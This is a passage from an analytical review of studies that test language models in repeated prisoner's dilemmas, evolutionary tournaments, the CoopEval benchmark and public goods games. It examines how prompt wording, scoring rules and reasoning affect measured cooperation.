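| "Maximize your own number of points." | Always-defect | ≈ Always-defect | ≈ Always-defect | ≈ Win-stay lose-shift | Grim |
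| "Think about winning." | Always-defect | ≈ Always-defect | Always-defect | ≈ Grim | Grim |
| "Play like a pro." | ≈ Win-stay lose-shift | ≈ Grim | ≈ Grim | ≈ Win-stay lose-shift | Grim |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | Always-cooperate | ≈ Forgiver | Always-cooperate | ≈ Forgiver | ≈ Forgiver |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare." | Forgiver | ≈ Always-cooperate | ≈ Forgiver | Forgiver | ≈ Forgiver |
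| "Think about fair outcomes." | Forgiver | ≈ Always-cooperate | ≈ Forgiver | ≈ Forgiver | ≈ Forgiver |
| "Be a saint." | Always-cooperate | Always-cooperate | Always-cooperate | Always-cooperate | ≈ Forgiver |

Unsurprisingly, models defect when told to exploit someone. The third sentence, "Maximize your own number of points", is more troubling because it looks harmless. It added no information about the game, since the prompt already defined the model's reward as its total points. Yet Claude, which had cooperated in four of the five situations, now defected in all 250 answers. Gemini and GPT-4o also defected every time, except after mutual cooperation, when they cooperated in 12 and 15 of 50 trials, respectively. GPT-5 and Llama still opened with cooperation every time.

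Constant defection is also a poor way to follow the instruction. Two copies of Claude would each earn 1 point per round with the sentence and 3 without it. Perhaps the sentence leads some models to answer as if there were only one round, since Claude and GPT-4o always defected in the single-round game even without it.

The equilibrium test does not count this as a mistake. With a 1 percent stopping probability, always-defect is a Nash equilibrium and Claude's original strategy is not. A benchmark that counted equilibrium strategies would therefore score Claude higher for always defecting, even though it earns only a third of the points against its own copy.

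Many studies routinely include a goal of this kind. Tewolde and colleagues tell models to maximize their total points. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar instruction for games of 100 rounds. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) instructs models to seek the highest cumulative payoff and also tells them that mutual defection is the equilibrium. The effect in these studies may be larger or smaller than in Pal and colleagues' test, since the wording differs and Tewolde and colleagues ask models to reason step by step.

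A comparison of model generations could easily mislead, because the result depends on the wording of the prompt. Suppose a benchmark measures how often GPT-4o and GPT-5 cooperate with their own copies. According to the inferred strategies, both cooperate 100 percent of the time when the prompt has no added sentence. With "Maximize your own number of points", GPT-4o cooperates 0 percent of the time and GPT-5 100 percent, which would look like a dramatic improvement. With "Try to get more points than the other agent", both hardly ever cooperate.

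Leaving the goal out does not solve the problem, because each model then has to infer what the user wants, and a new version may infer something different. It seems better to treat the goal as a variable. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), in which models write programs that play for them, does this by comparing a plain score-maximizing objective with cooperative and deceptive ones.

### How far to trust the inferred strategies

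Asking for strategies directly has practical advantages. Testing a model in one condition takes 250 one-letter answers, and the result does not depend on which other models are in the test. Once researchers have recorded a model's five probabilities, they can calculate how it would score against later models, even after its developer has withdrawn it. Few other methods would allow comparisons with withdrawn models.

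But five probabilities describe a model fully only if it ignores everything before the previous round. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* that theorists have mostly studied strategies with this one-round memory because longer memories quickly become unwieldy. Two rounds have 16 possible outcomes, so a strategy that remembers both needs 16 conditional probabilities, plus five for the first two rounds.

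Pal and colleagues asked about all 21 situations and found that the extra round matters. When Claude saw only that it had exploited the other player in the previous round, it cooperated in all 50 trials. When it also saw the round before that, it defected in all 50 trials for three of the four possible outcomes of that earlier round. Only the two-round strategies of Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 count as partners. Gemini's and Llama's are not even Nash equilibria. Memory-one strategies also cannot capture GPT-5's defection in round ten, because it depends on the round number.

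Much longer histories can matter more. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play copies of themselves in four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with between 0 and 80 past rounds visible. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 percent of the time when shown two past rounds and 21 percent when shown 80. Replacing the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length restored much of the cooperation, so the content of the history was at least partly responsible. Llama 3.3 70B, however, cooperated consistently in several of the games. How well a short prompt predicts behavior in a long relationship may therefore depend on the model.

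Pal and colleagues' real matches could not settle this because they tested the inferred strategies only in the opening round and after mutual cooperation. The alternative is to infer strategies from play that includes defections. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) replays each match's history to a library of known strategies and counts how often each strategy predicts the model's next move. This method uses the whole history, but it can tell the strategies apart only if the matches include enough defections.

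The strategy a model announces is weaker evidence. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, GPT-5.2 talked with people before the first round and proposed tit-for-tat in about half of those conversations. Tit-for-tat never cooperates after mutual defection, but GPT-5, an earlier version, always did in Pal and colleagues' basic test.

The 50 repeats are also less informative than they look. The researchers set the temperature to 0 for every model except GPT-5, so most repeats were nearly identical, and all 50 answers agreed in 18 of the 25 cells of the basic experiment. The article gives a confidence interval of 93 to 100 percent for a unanimous cooperative result, but this applies only to repeating the question with the same wording.

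Small changes in wording affected how often the models cooperated. In the two-round experiment, the round-two prompt gave the same information as the basic prompt, except that it said "first round" instead of "previous round" and stated that this was the second round. After mutual defection, Llama cooperated 28 times out of 50 with the basic prompt and all 50 times with the round-two prompt, while Gemini's count fell from 21 to 4. The story around the game, an assigned persona and the format of the history can also change a model's choices.

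Results for two models may have been unstable even with the same wording. The supplement contains two sets of counts for the stopping-probability experiment, and they disagree for Gemini and GPT-4o. At a stopping probability of 0.01, GPT-4o cooperated after mutual defection in 17 of 50 trials in one table and 41 in another. If these are separate runs, results vary between runs much more than the confidence intervals suggest. If one table contains a clerical error, some of the published strategies may be wrong.

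GPT-4o also played the single-round game differently in a later study. It defected in all 50 of Pal and colleagues' trials, but in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) it was the only one of nine models that did not defect essentially every time.

Llama may have cooperated unconditionally in the single-round game because it favored the first option listed. L was the cooperative option in every prompt and always came first, and Akata and colleagues had found that several models favored the first option. Llama chose R in many other situations, so this preference cannot explain all of its answers, but swapping the two letters in half of the trials would have shown how much it mattered.

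## Tournaments and CoopEval: scores that depend on the other players

Pal and colleagues tried to describe each model by itself, but a model's score in a tournament is the points it earns against the other entrants. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran Axelrod-style tournaments with language models among the players and added a simple form of natural selection.

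### Seven evolutionary tournaments

Six of their seven tournaments began with 24 players, two copies each of ten programs and two language models. The programs included tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift, a random player and a "Bayesian" player, which works out which of four simple strategies its opponent is most likely using and plays the best response. Each player met every other player once, for a total of 276 matches, with the conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. High-scoring strategies then gained copies at the expense of low-scoring ones, and the new population played again, for a total of five phases.

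If a strategy has N copies and earns F points per move, and the average over all strategies is A, it gets N × (F/A)² copies in the next phase, rounded to a whole number. Squaring the ratio makes selection harsher. A final adjustment keeps the population at 24.

After every round the match ended with a probability of 10, 25 or 75 percent, depending on the tournament, and no match went beyond 30 rounds. The continuation probability δ was therefore 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. The threshold for these payoffs is 0.5, so cooperation could be an equilibrium in the first two settings but not in the third. Each model saw the chance of ending in its prompt, along with instructions to maximize its total score and give its reasoning before its move. The models made 31,949 decisions.

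The older pair of models was GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer pair was GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last tournament had four copies each of the two newer models, Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian player and the random player, with no other programs. The table shows how often the models cooperated.

| Tournament | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% chance of ending | 63.1% | 80.9% | – |
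| Older models, 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | – |
| Newer models, 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | – |
| Newer models, 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | – |
| Newer models, 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | – |
| Newer models, 10%, random player always kept in | 84.4% | 87.3% | – |
| Mostly language models, 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% | 95.8% |

The 75 percent tournament separated the two companies' models most clearly. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected almost every time, which is the best strategy in theory, and ended with 16 of the 24 places. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and had no places left by the third phase. In one explanation, it mentioned the 75 percent chance of ending but cooperated anyway to "foster trust".

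Payne and Alloui-Cros also calculated how often each model cooperated after each outcome of the previous round. These are the figures from the last tournament:

| Model | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited | After exploiting the other | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |

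They conclude that Google's models are ruthless, OpenAI's are too cooperative and Anthropic's are the most forgiving. The differences between these models are large enough to take seriously, but I would not assume they hold for the companies' other models.

Each tournament ran only once, with one small model from each company. OpenAI's larger GPT-4o defected in all 50 of Pal and colleagues' one-round trials, which is hard to reconcile with a company-wide tendency to cooperate with every opponent.

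Some of the population results also depend more on the update rule than on the players. A strategy with two copies normally has to score about 12 percent above the average to gain a copy, or about 13 percent below it to lose one. In the 25 percent tournament with the newer models, every strategy kept the same number of copies over five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this setting an equilibrium "sweet spot", but rounding the number of copies would produce the same result whenever the scores are fairly close.

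Random match lengths added more noise. Gemini's average score per match against win-stay lose-shift rose from 29.3 points for the older model to 37.7 for the newer one. Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute the rise to steadier cooperation, but the newer model played only 20 of these matches, and they seem to have been unusually long. No opponent can earn much more than 3 points a round from win-stay lose-shift over a long match, so an average of 37.7 requires matches of about twelve rounds. The rules produce fewer than ten on average.

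The models' written reasons are harder to interpret. Two other language models classified a tenth of them. By their classifications, Gemini mentioned the likely length of the match about 95 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for OpenAI's models. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that this reasoning produces the decisions. Their best example is a rare case in which Gemini cooperated in the 75 percent tournament after miscalculating the average match length as four rounds instead of 1.33. The mistake is consistent with the decision to cooperate, but one case cannot show that the reasoning usually determines the choice.

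In the tournaments, both companies' newer models cooperated more than their older ones at 10 and at 25 percent, with the same prompt and the same ten programs, and scored more points per move. At 25 percent, however, OpenAI's rank fell from seventh to eighth even though its score rose from 2.57 to 2.66, because the other players' scores rose too.

### A hundred models in one table

*LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes a much larger round-robin tournament, with more than 100 models and about 10,000 games. Within a model series, larger models defected less than smaller ones. The correlation between a model's defection rate and its win rate was below 0.5. GLM-4.5 reached the top 15 while cooperating often, partly by talking its opponents into draws.

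This is hard to check from the post, which omits the prompt, payoffs, number of rounds and error bars, and refers readers to another site for the rankings, transcripts and method. A hundred models form 4,950 pairs, so 10,000 games are only about two per pair. Counting wins is also an odd way to score a prisoner's dilemma, since a player can finish ahead of its opponent only by defecting more often.

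Even if the size effect is real, it is not a trend over time, because companies often release the small and large models of a series together. A small model may also defect because it interprets the game less accurately.

### How a ranking can flip

Suppose three programs play ten-round games against each other, with the usual payoffs. The first edition of the tournament includes always-defect, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate. In the second, another tit-for-tat replaces always-cooperate.

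| Player | Edition | Points against its two opponents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | First | 14 against tit-for-tat, 50 against always-cooperate | 32 |
| Tit-for-tat | First | 9 against always-defect, 30 against always-cooperate | 19.5 |
| Always-defect | Second | 14 against each tit-for-tat | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | Second | 9 against always-defect, 30 against the other tit-for-tat | 19.5 |

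Always-defect wins the first edition easily and loses the second, although neither it nor tit-for-tat has changed. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that a new version of always-defect had become much worse at the game. Adding matches against a player's own copy would not change the winners. Always-defect would still lead by 24.7 to 23 in the first edition and trail by 12.7 to 23 in the second.

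The same calculation works for a large field in which both players meet the same mix of opponents. Let c, d and t be the shares of always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat. Always-defect averages 50c + 10d + 14t points, and tit-for-tat averages 30c + 9d + 30t. Always-defect is therefore ahead when

20c + d > 16t.

If there are no other defectors, it needs just over 44 percent of the field to cooperate unconditionally. Retiring the most easily exploited old models from a leaderboard could therefore lower an exploitative model's rank even though that model hasn't changed.

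Something similar happened in the evolutionary tournaments. When each round had a 10 percent chance of being the last, GPT-4o mini grew from two copies to three in the field full of programs, but shrank from four to three in the field of mostly language models. Both GPT-4o mini and Gemini cooperated more in the second field. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini adapted to more sophisticated opponents. A simpler explanation for much of its increase is that more cooperative partners gave it more opportunities to continue cooperating after mutual cooperation, which it did 99.2 percent of the time in both fields.

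Knight and colleagues worked out what would have happened in Axelrod's second tournament if any one, two, three or four of 209 later strategies had joined the original 63, which makes almost 79 million possible tournaments. Tit-for-tat won 85 percent of those with one newcomer, 72 percent with two, 61 percent with three and 75 percent with four. It usually won while the original entries made up most of the field, but its win rate varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on how many strategies were added.

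### CoopEval's four games

Tewolde and colleagues designed *CoopEval*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, to compare models and find out which rules help them cooperate. Its design takes into account that a model's score depends on the other players.

The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model was told to maximize its own total points, in a prompt that used neutral labels for the actions and did not name the game. The model gave a probability for each action, and the harness drew the move from those probabilities. Every combination of models played each game three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total.

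The four games were the three-player public goods game described earlier, a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and two less familiar games.

In the traveler's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. If both say 5, each gets 5 points, but either could get 6 by saying 4 instead. The same incentive to go one lower applies at 4 and at 3, until both players end up at 2.

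In the trust game, the first player decides whether to invest, and the second decides, without seeing that choice, whether to share the proceeds. If the first invests and the second shares, each gets 10. If the first invests and the second keeps everything, the second gets 20 and the first gets 0. The game is a looser kind of social dilemma than the others because only the second player always gains by defecting, while the first does better by investing if the second shares.

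Models played each game once in its plain form, and then with one of these additions:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a continuation probability of 0.8 and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent history. In a fuller version, they also see the history of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator move for them, under rules that everyone knows in advance.
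- **Contracts:** players can agree to payments that depend on what each of them does.

For the last two, the models wrote the proposals and voted on them. A good contract for the prisoner's dilemma is easy to write. If a defector has to pay a cooperating partner 2 points, cooperating earns 2 whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1. A good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it and defects for a player who delegates alone, so delegating is never worse than choosing a move oneself.

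Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four additions can support full cooperation in equilibrium, although only in a weaker kind of equilibrium for the simpler version of reputation. If rational players could cooperate in every case, differences in the results must come from how the models handle each set of rules. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, as in the ordinary repeated game.

The team ran every match for 15 rounds, which avoided the random match lengths that had caused problems in the evolutionary tournaments. They weighted each round by the chance that a randomly ended game would have reached it. This gives nearly the same expected score as ending games at random, with much less luck involved.

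### Three ways to score a model

The simplest measure is the mean payoff, a model's average over all its match-ups with the six players. It shows how well the model does when every player is equally common, including those that are easy to exploit.

The second measure, fitness, estimates how well a model would do once users had moved to the more successful models. It uses replicator dynamics, a standard tool for studying evolution in games. All six models begin with equal shares of a population. At each step, the calculation multiplies each model's share by e raised to 0.1 times its current payoff, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. A model's fitness is its payoff against the population after 1,000 steps.

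Deviation ratings, the third measure, treat the choice of a model as a game between users. The method looks for patterns of choices in which no user would gain by always sending one particular model instead. It picks the pattern that most strongly discourages switching, then ranks models by how little a user would lose by switching to them. Adding an exact copy of a model does not change this ranking, so a company could not skew a leaderboard by entering the same model five times. Removing always-cooperate, the other half of the change in the example above, could still change the ranking.

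In one public goods example with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff in the original population and the second-lowest at the end. Its high initial payoff came from exploiting players whose share of the population then shrank.

### What helped models cooperate

To combine the games, Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that players get 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The table applies the same scale to each game separately. The last column shows the average after replicator dynamics had changed the population. This average could not be calculated for reputation.

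| Rules | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, simple | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
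| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts worked best on average and were the only addition that did well in the public goods game. Repetition was very effective in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game but recovered only about a third of the possible gain in the other two games. A benchmark that used only the repeated prisoner's dilemma would overstate how well these models cooperate over time.

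More information about reputations made the results slightly worse. The models may have processed the longer histories less well, or the extra detail may have given them more reasons for suspicion.

In the plain games, selection removed the more cooperative players and lowered everyone's payoff. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it favored models that cooperated with each other, and the surviving population earned nearly the full payoff available from cooperation.

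The two versions of Gemini did best overall and GPT-4o did worst. The finer differences between models are less reliable because each combination had only three repeats, and Tewolde and colleagues rely on the aggregated results. In the prisoner's dilemma with fuller reputations, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.09 points when the prompt showed three past rounds and 1.80 when it showed four, a jump that the extra round of history doesn't obviously explain.

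### Less cooperative, or better at following instructions?

The five recent players almost always defected in the plain one-shot games, whether or not they could reason first. GPT-4o, from May 2024, cooperated about half the time, but about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues write in their summary for general readers that "smarter AI models tend to behave more selfishly".

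One objection to this reading is that the prompt told the models to maximize their own points, so a model that defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma has followed its instructions. Pal and colleagues showed that such an instruction can strongly affect repeated play too. The recent models hardly ever mentioned trust or the common good in their explanations, which is consistent with their following the prompt.

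GPT-4o's cooperation doesn't seem to come from goodwill either. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which it recognized that one action was always better but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Unpredictability helps in rock-paper-scissors, but not when one action is always better. A score of 50 percent cooperation may therefore reflect a mistake about strategy, and later models that defect every time may just have stopped making that mistake.

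The recent models also cooperated when doing so benefited them. In the prisoner's dilemma with contracts or repetition, they often reached the cooperative outcome and usually justified it by self-interest. This pattern doesn't fit a general loss of willingness to cooperate, but it is close to how a purely selfish player would behave.

The instruction to maximize points cannot be the whole explanation for defection, because Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 defected in Pal and colleagues' one-round game without it. GPT-5.2 also often defected in the first round of the repeated public goods game and traveler's dilemma, when opening with cooperation could have raised its score. This reflects either poor strategy or a tendency to avoid cooperating first.

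But GPT-4o also defected every time in Pal and colleagues' one-round game, where the temperature was 0 and the model had to answer with one letter. In *CoopEval*, the temperature was 1, and the model reasoned in writing before giving probabilities. Of these two setups, only *CoopEval* shows the apparent decline in cooperation from GPT-4o to its successors, and that decline depends on a single older model.

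On balance, the one-shot results are better evidence that recent models consistently pursue a stated goal than that they have become less cooperative. Gemini without reasoning and Qwen3-30B also defected, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning before answering causes the defections. Earlier studies had linked selfish play to reasoning models in particular. To explain the change, Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even their ordinary models on text written by reasoning models. Varying the stated goal would help show whether models defect because they are following instructions or because they are disposed to defect.

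GPT-4o's presence also affected the other models' scores. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a model that always defects gets 1 point against each of five defectors and an average of 2 against a sixth player that cooperates half the time. Its average over all six is 7/6, or 1.17 points, which is what GPT-5.2 and Gemini without reasoning scored. Without GPT-4o in the tournament, both would drop to 1.00 even if they played the same way.

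### Making scores comparable

One remedy is to have every model play the same fixed opponents. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) used 240 established strategies and repeated each pairing 20 times. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 percent chance of ending after each round. A new model could play the same programs years later, and its score would not depend on which other models were popular.

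Singh and colleagues do not name the language models they tested, so nobody can use their results as a baseline. One of their tables also looks wrong. It lists an average payoff of 4.25 for the AI players, who cooperated 81 percent of the time. At the stated payoffs, a player with that cooperation rate cannot earn more than about 3.4 points per round, even if its opponent always cooperates. The table may use a different scale, but they do not describe one.

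Fixed programs also have drawbacks. Models have probably read about the famous ones, and doing well against tit-for-tat is weak evidence of how a model would deal with another company's model. Scores also depend on which programs are chosen, as the three-player example shows, so even an average over 240 programs reflects that choice.

A frozen roster of language models would be closer to real use. Organizers would score each new model only on its games against the same dated snapshots. This works only while the snapshots remain available, so models with public weights are the safer choice. Axelrod's tournaments show that a roster can disappear. According to Knight and colleagues, the code for the first tournament is lost, but the entries to the second survived on a university website, and the team has since archived them with automated tests.

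The third remedy is to publish the result of every match-up as well as the average. A reader can use the scores of 14, 50, 9 and 30 in the example above, plus 10 for two defectors, to rank always-defect and tit-for-tat for any mix of the three programs. Tewolde and colleagues publish payoffs for each match-up. If a later edition keeps some of the same models, readers can compare the results for pairings that appear in both editions.

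The number of possible combinations of models grows quickly with the number of players in each game. If different seat assignments count separately, six models produce 36 combinations in a two-player game and 216 in a three-player game, even if each is played only once. A hundred models would produce 10,000 and a million, respectively. A large public leaderboard would therefore have to test new models against a small common set of opponents and publish those results separately from the overall ranking.

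## Public goods games and the claim that reasoning models free-ride

In 2025, two research teams reported that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, contribute much less to a common pool than ordinary models. The strongest version of the claim is that any model that reasons well will free-ride, because it will work out that free-riding pays whatever the others do, and that groups of such models will end up poorer than groups that don't work this out. On this view, each generation of models should cooperate less than the last, since developers have made their models more capable largely by improving their reasoning.

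### Less giving after more reasoning

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a one-shot public goods game with four players. Each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them all or puts them all into a pool, which is doubled and split equally among the four. A contributor gets back only 50 of its own 100 points, but all four end with 200 if everyone contributes and with 100 if nobody does. The prompt did not give the models a goal.

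When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 percent of 100 trials. When it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in 33 percent, and most of the drop came by five or six steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut contributions by more than half.

Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models, again with 100 trials each. They used the public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma, and the dictator game, in which a player decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. Each cell shows the result without reasoning, followed by the result with reasoning.

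| Pair | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperated | Public goods, contributed | Dictator game, points given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% | 50, 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% | 47, 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% | 49, 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% | 41, 32 |

All twelve comparisons go in the same direction, which is the best evidence for the claim, but the differences vary greatly in size. DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning.

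The researchers also had groups of four play ten rounds, with every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average and groups of o1 earned 740. These figures appear to be a group's total gain compared with every member keeping all their points. Each contribution adds a net 100 points to the group, so the maximum gain from 40 contributions is 4,000. If so, the earnings give the same information as the contribution rates, about 98 and 19 percent.

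In mixed groups with two copies of each model, GPT-4o began by contributing 95 percent of the time and o1 20 percent. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 somewhat more, and the group's overall contribution rate ended below 50 percent. Within these groups o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

### Adding rewards and punishments

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether models would also pay to enforce cooperation. They adapted Gürerk and colleagues' 2006 experiment with human participants. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every copy joins one of two groups, called institutions, and decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplies each group's contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among its members.

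In one institution, members can then spend up to 20 further tokens on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gives another member one token, and each token spent on a punishment takes three from another member. The other institution has no sanctions. If all seven copies contribute everything in the same institution and nobody punishes, each ends the round with 52 tokens. If nobody contributes, each ends with 40.

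The team counted a player as free-riding in any round in which it contributed five tokens or fewer. Most models played five full games, but o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning effort played only one each because of the cost.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
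| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and over 90 percent of them ended up in the institution with sanctions. Three of the four ordinary models also chose it almost every time. People punished more often than they rewarded, whereas all the models did the reverse.

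Every ordinary model contributed more than every reasoning model, but the ordinary models did not always earn more. GPT-4o mini contributed far more than o1-preview or o3-mini at low effort, yet earned less than both. Without punishments, a group that contributes c tokens per player earns an average of 40 + 0.6c tokens per player. For o3-mini at high effort, this is 47.5 tokens, about ten more than it earned. Punishments must account for the difference, because each one destroys four tokens (one spent and three taken away), while rewards only move tokens between players. If nobody in this group had contributed or punished, each player would have earned 40 tokens, which is more than the group's actual average.

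Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also rewrote the prompt as a story about a "community project" in which members make "investments". The share of free-riding by o1-mini fell from 69 to 46 percent, while Llama's contributions stayed the same. They conclude that the wording did not significantly change behavior, but they ran the new prompt only once per model, which is too little to tell whether a drop this large is noise. The new prompt also included an instruction to think about what was best for themselves "and potentially for the community's overall success", so the story was not the only change.

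### Which comparisons isolate reasoning?

Isolating the effect of reasoning requires comparing one model with reasoning on and off. Most of the evidence above compares different models, so other differences in training could explain any of the gaps between them. Li and Shirado assume that GPT-4o and o1 share training data and methods because their release dates, May and December 2024, are close. Llama and o1-mini come from different companies.

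GPT-4o is also an unreliable baseline. It cooperated in 95 of 100 trials of Li and Shirado's one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but in none of the 50 trials of Pal and colleagues' version. It answered directly in both. The results may differ because Li and Shirado's prompt describes cooperating as giving points to a partner, while Pal and colleagues' prompt lists payoffs for two letters. The gap between these two GPT-4o results is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and o1.

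Contributions don't consistently rise or fall with model size either. Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve small open-weight models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. In the last round of a public goods game, the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters contributed everything, the 14-billion model contributed half, and the 32-billion model contributed nothing. In the older Qwen2.5 family, the larger model contributed more than the smaller one (79 percent against 48 percent).

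The two 2025 studies contain three within-model comparisons, with differing results. GPT-4o contributed much less after writing out its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed only slightly less with extended thinking switched on. A single snapshot of o3-mini, tested at three levels of reasoning effort, contributed more on average as effort rose, although the high setting had only one run and more free-riding. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues required every model to give its reasoning before its decision, so their ordinary models also reasoned in writing, including GPT-4o, which never free-rode.

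Liu and colleagues made the largest set of such comparisons. They ran their seven models with and without written reasoning in the same three-player public goods game that Tewolde and colleagues used. They told the models to maximize their long-run payoff and set a 99 percent chance of another round. The table shows how often the models contributed at three lengths of visible history, first without reasoning and then with it.

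| Model | No past rounds visible | One visible | 80 visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0%, 8% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16%, 4% | 43%, 47% | 14%, 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0%, 0% | 86%, 73% | 9%, 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100%, 3% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100%, 4% | 97%, 90% | 70%, 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 95%, 66% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 34%, 11% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 98% |

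When models cannot see past rounds, they cannot respond to what others have done, so each round is effectively a one-shot game. In this condition, reasoning reduced contributions in five of the seven models, in two of them from 100 percent to almost nothing. This supports Li and Shirado's one-shot result. But with a single past round visible, Llama 3.3 and Qwen returned to full contribution with reasoning on. Their contributions seem to have depended on whether partners could reciprocate, which a general shift toward selfishness would not explain.

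With 80 rounds of history visible, reasoning halved Mistral's contributions, did not change Llama 3.3's, and raised Gemma's from zero to about half. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning often worsens the harm from long histories. They illustrate this with the game in which each model lost the most cooperation, which exaggerates the typical effect.

Some of the results without reasoning also look wrong. Gemma contributed 79 percent of the time when it could see three past rounds but never at any other history length. Mistral contributed 75 percent of the time with three past rounds and at least 95 percent of the time at every other length. Both figures are close to the results with reasoning at three rounds (71 percent for each model), so reasoning may have been left on by mistake in those runs.

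What a model reasons about can matter more than whether it reasons. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, and its contributions with 80 visible rounds rose from 50 to almost 100 percent. They chose the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98 percent ended in a contribution, so the training may simply have taught Mistral to contribute.

There seems to be fairly good evidence that reasoning can sharply reduce contributions in one-shot games, where a player earns the most points by keeping its own. The evidence for a general effect on cooperation is mixed. Reasoning also cannot be the only cause of free-riding, since Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models that don't use reasoning also defect in one-shot games. I would not infer from these results that cooperation has declined across model generations.

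### Paying to prevent a disaster that cannot happen

High contributions are not necessarily a good sign either. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which the value of contributing depends on a stated risk. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p.

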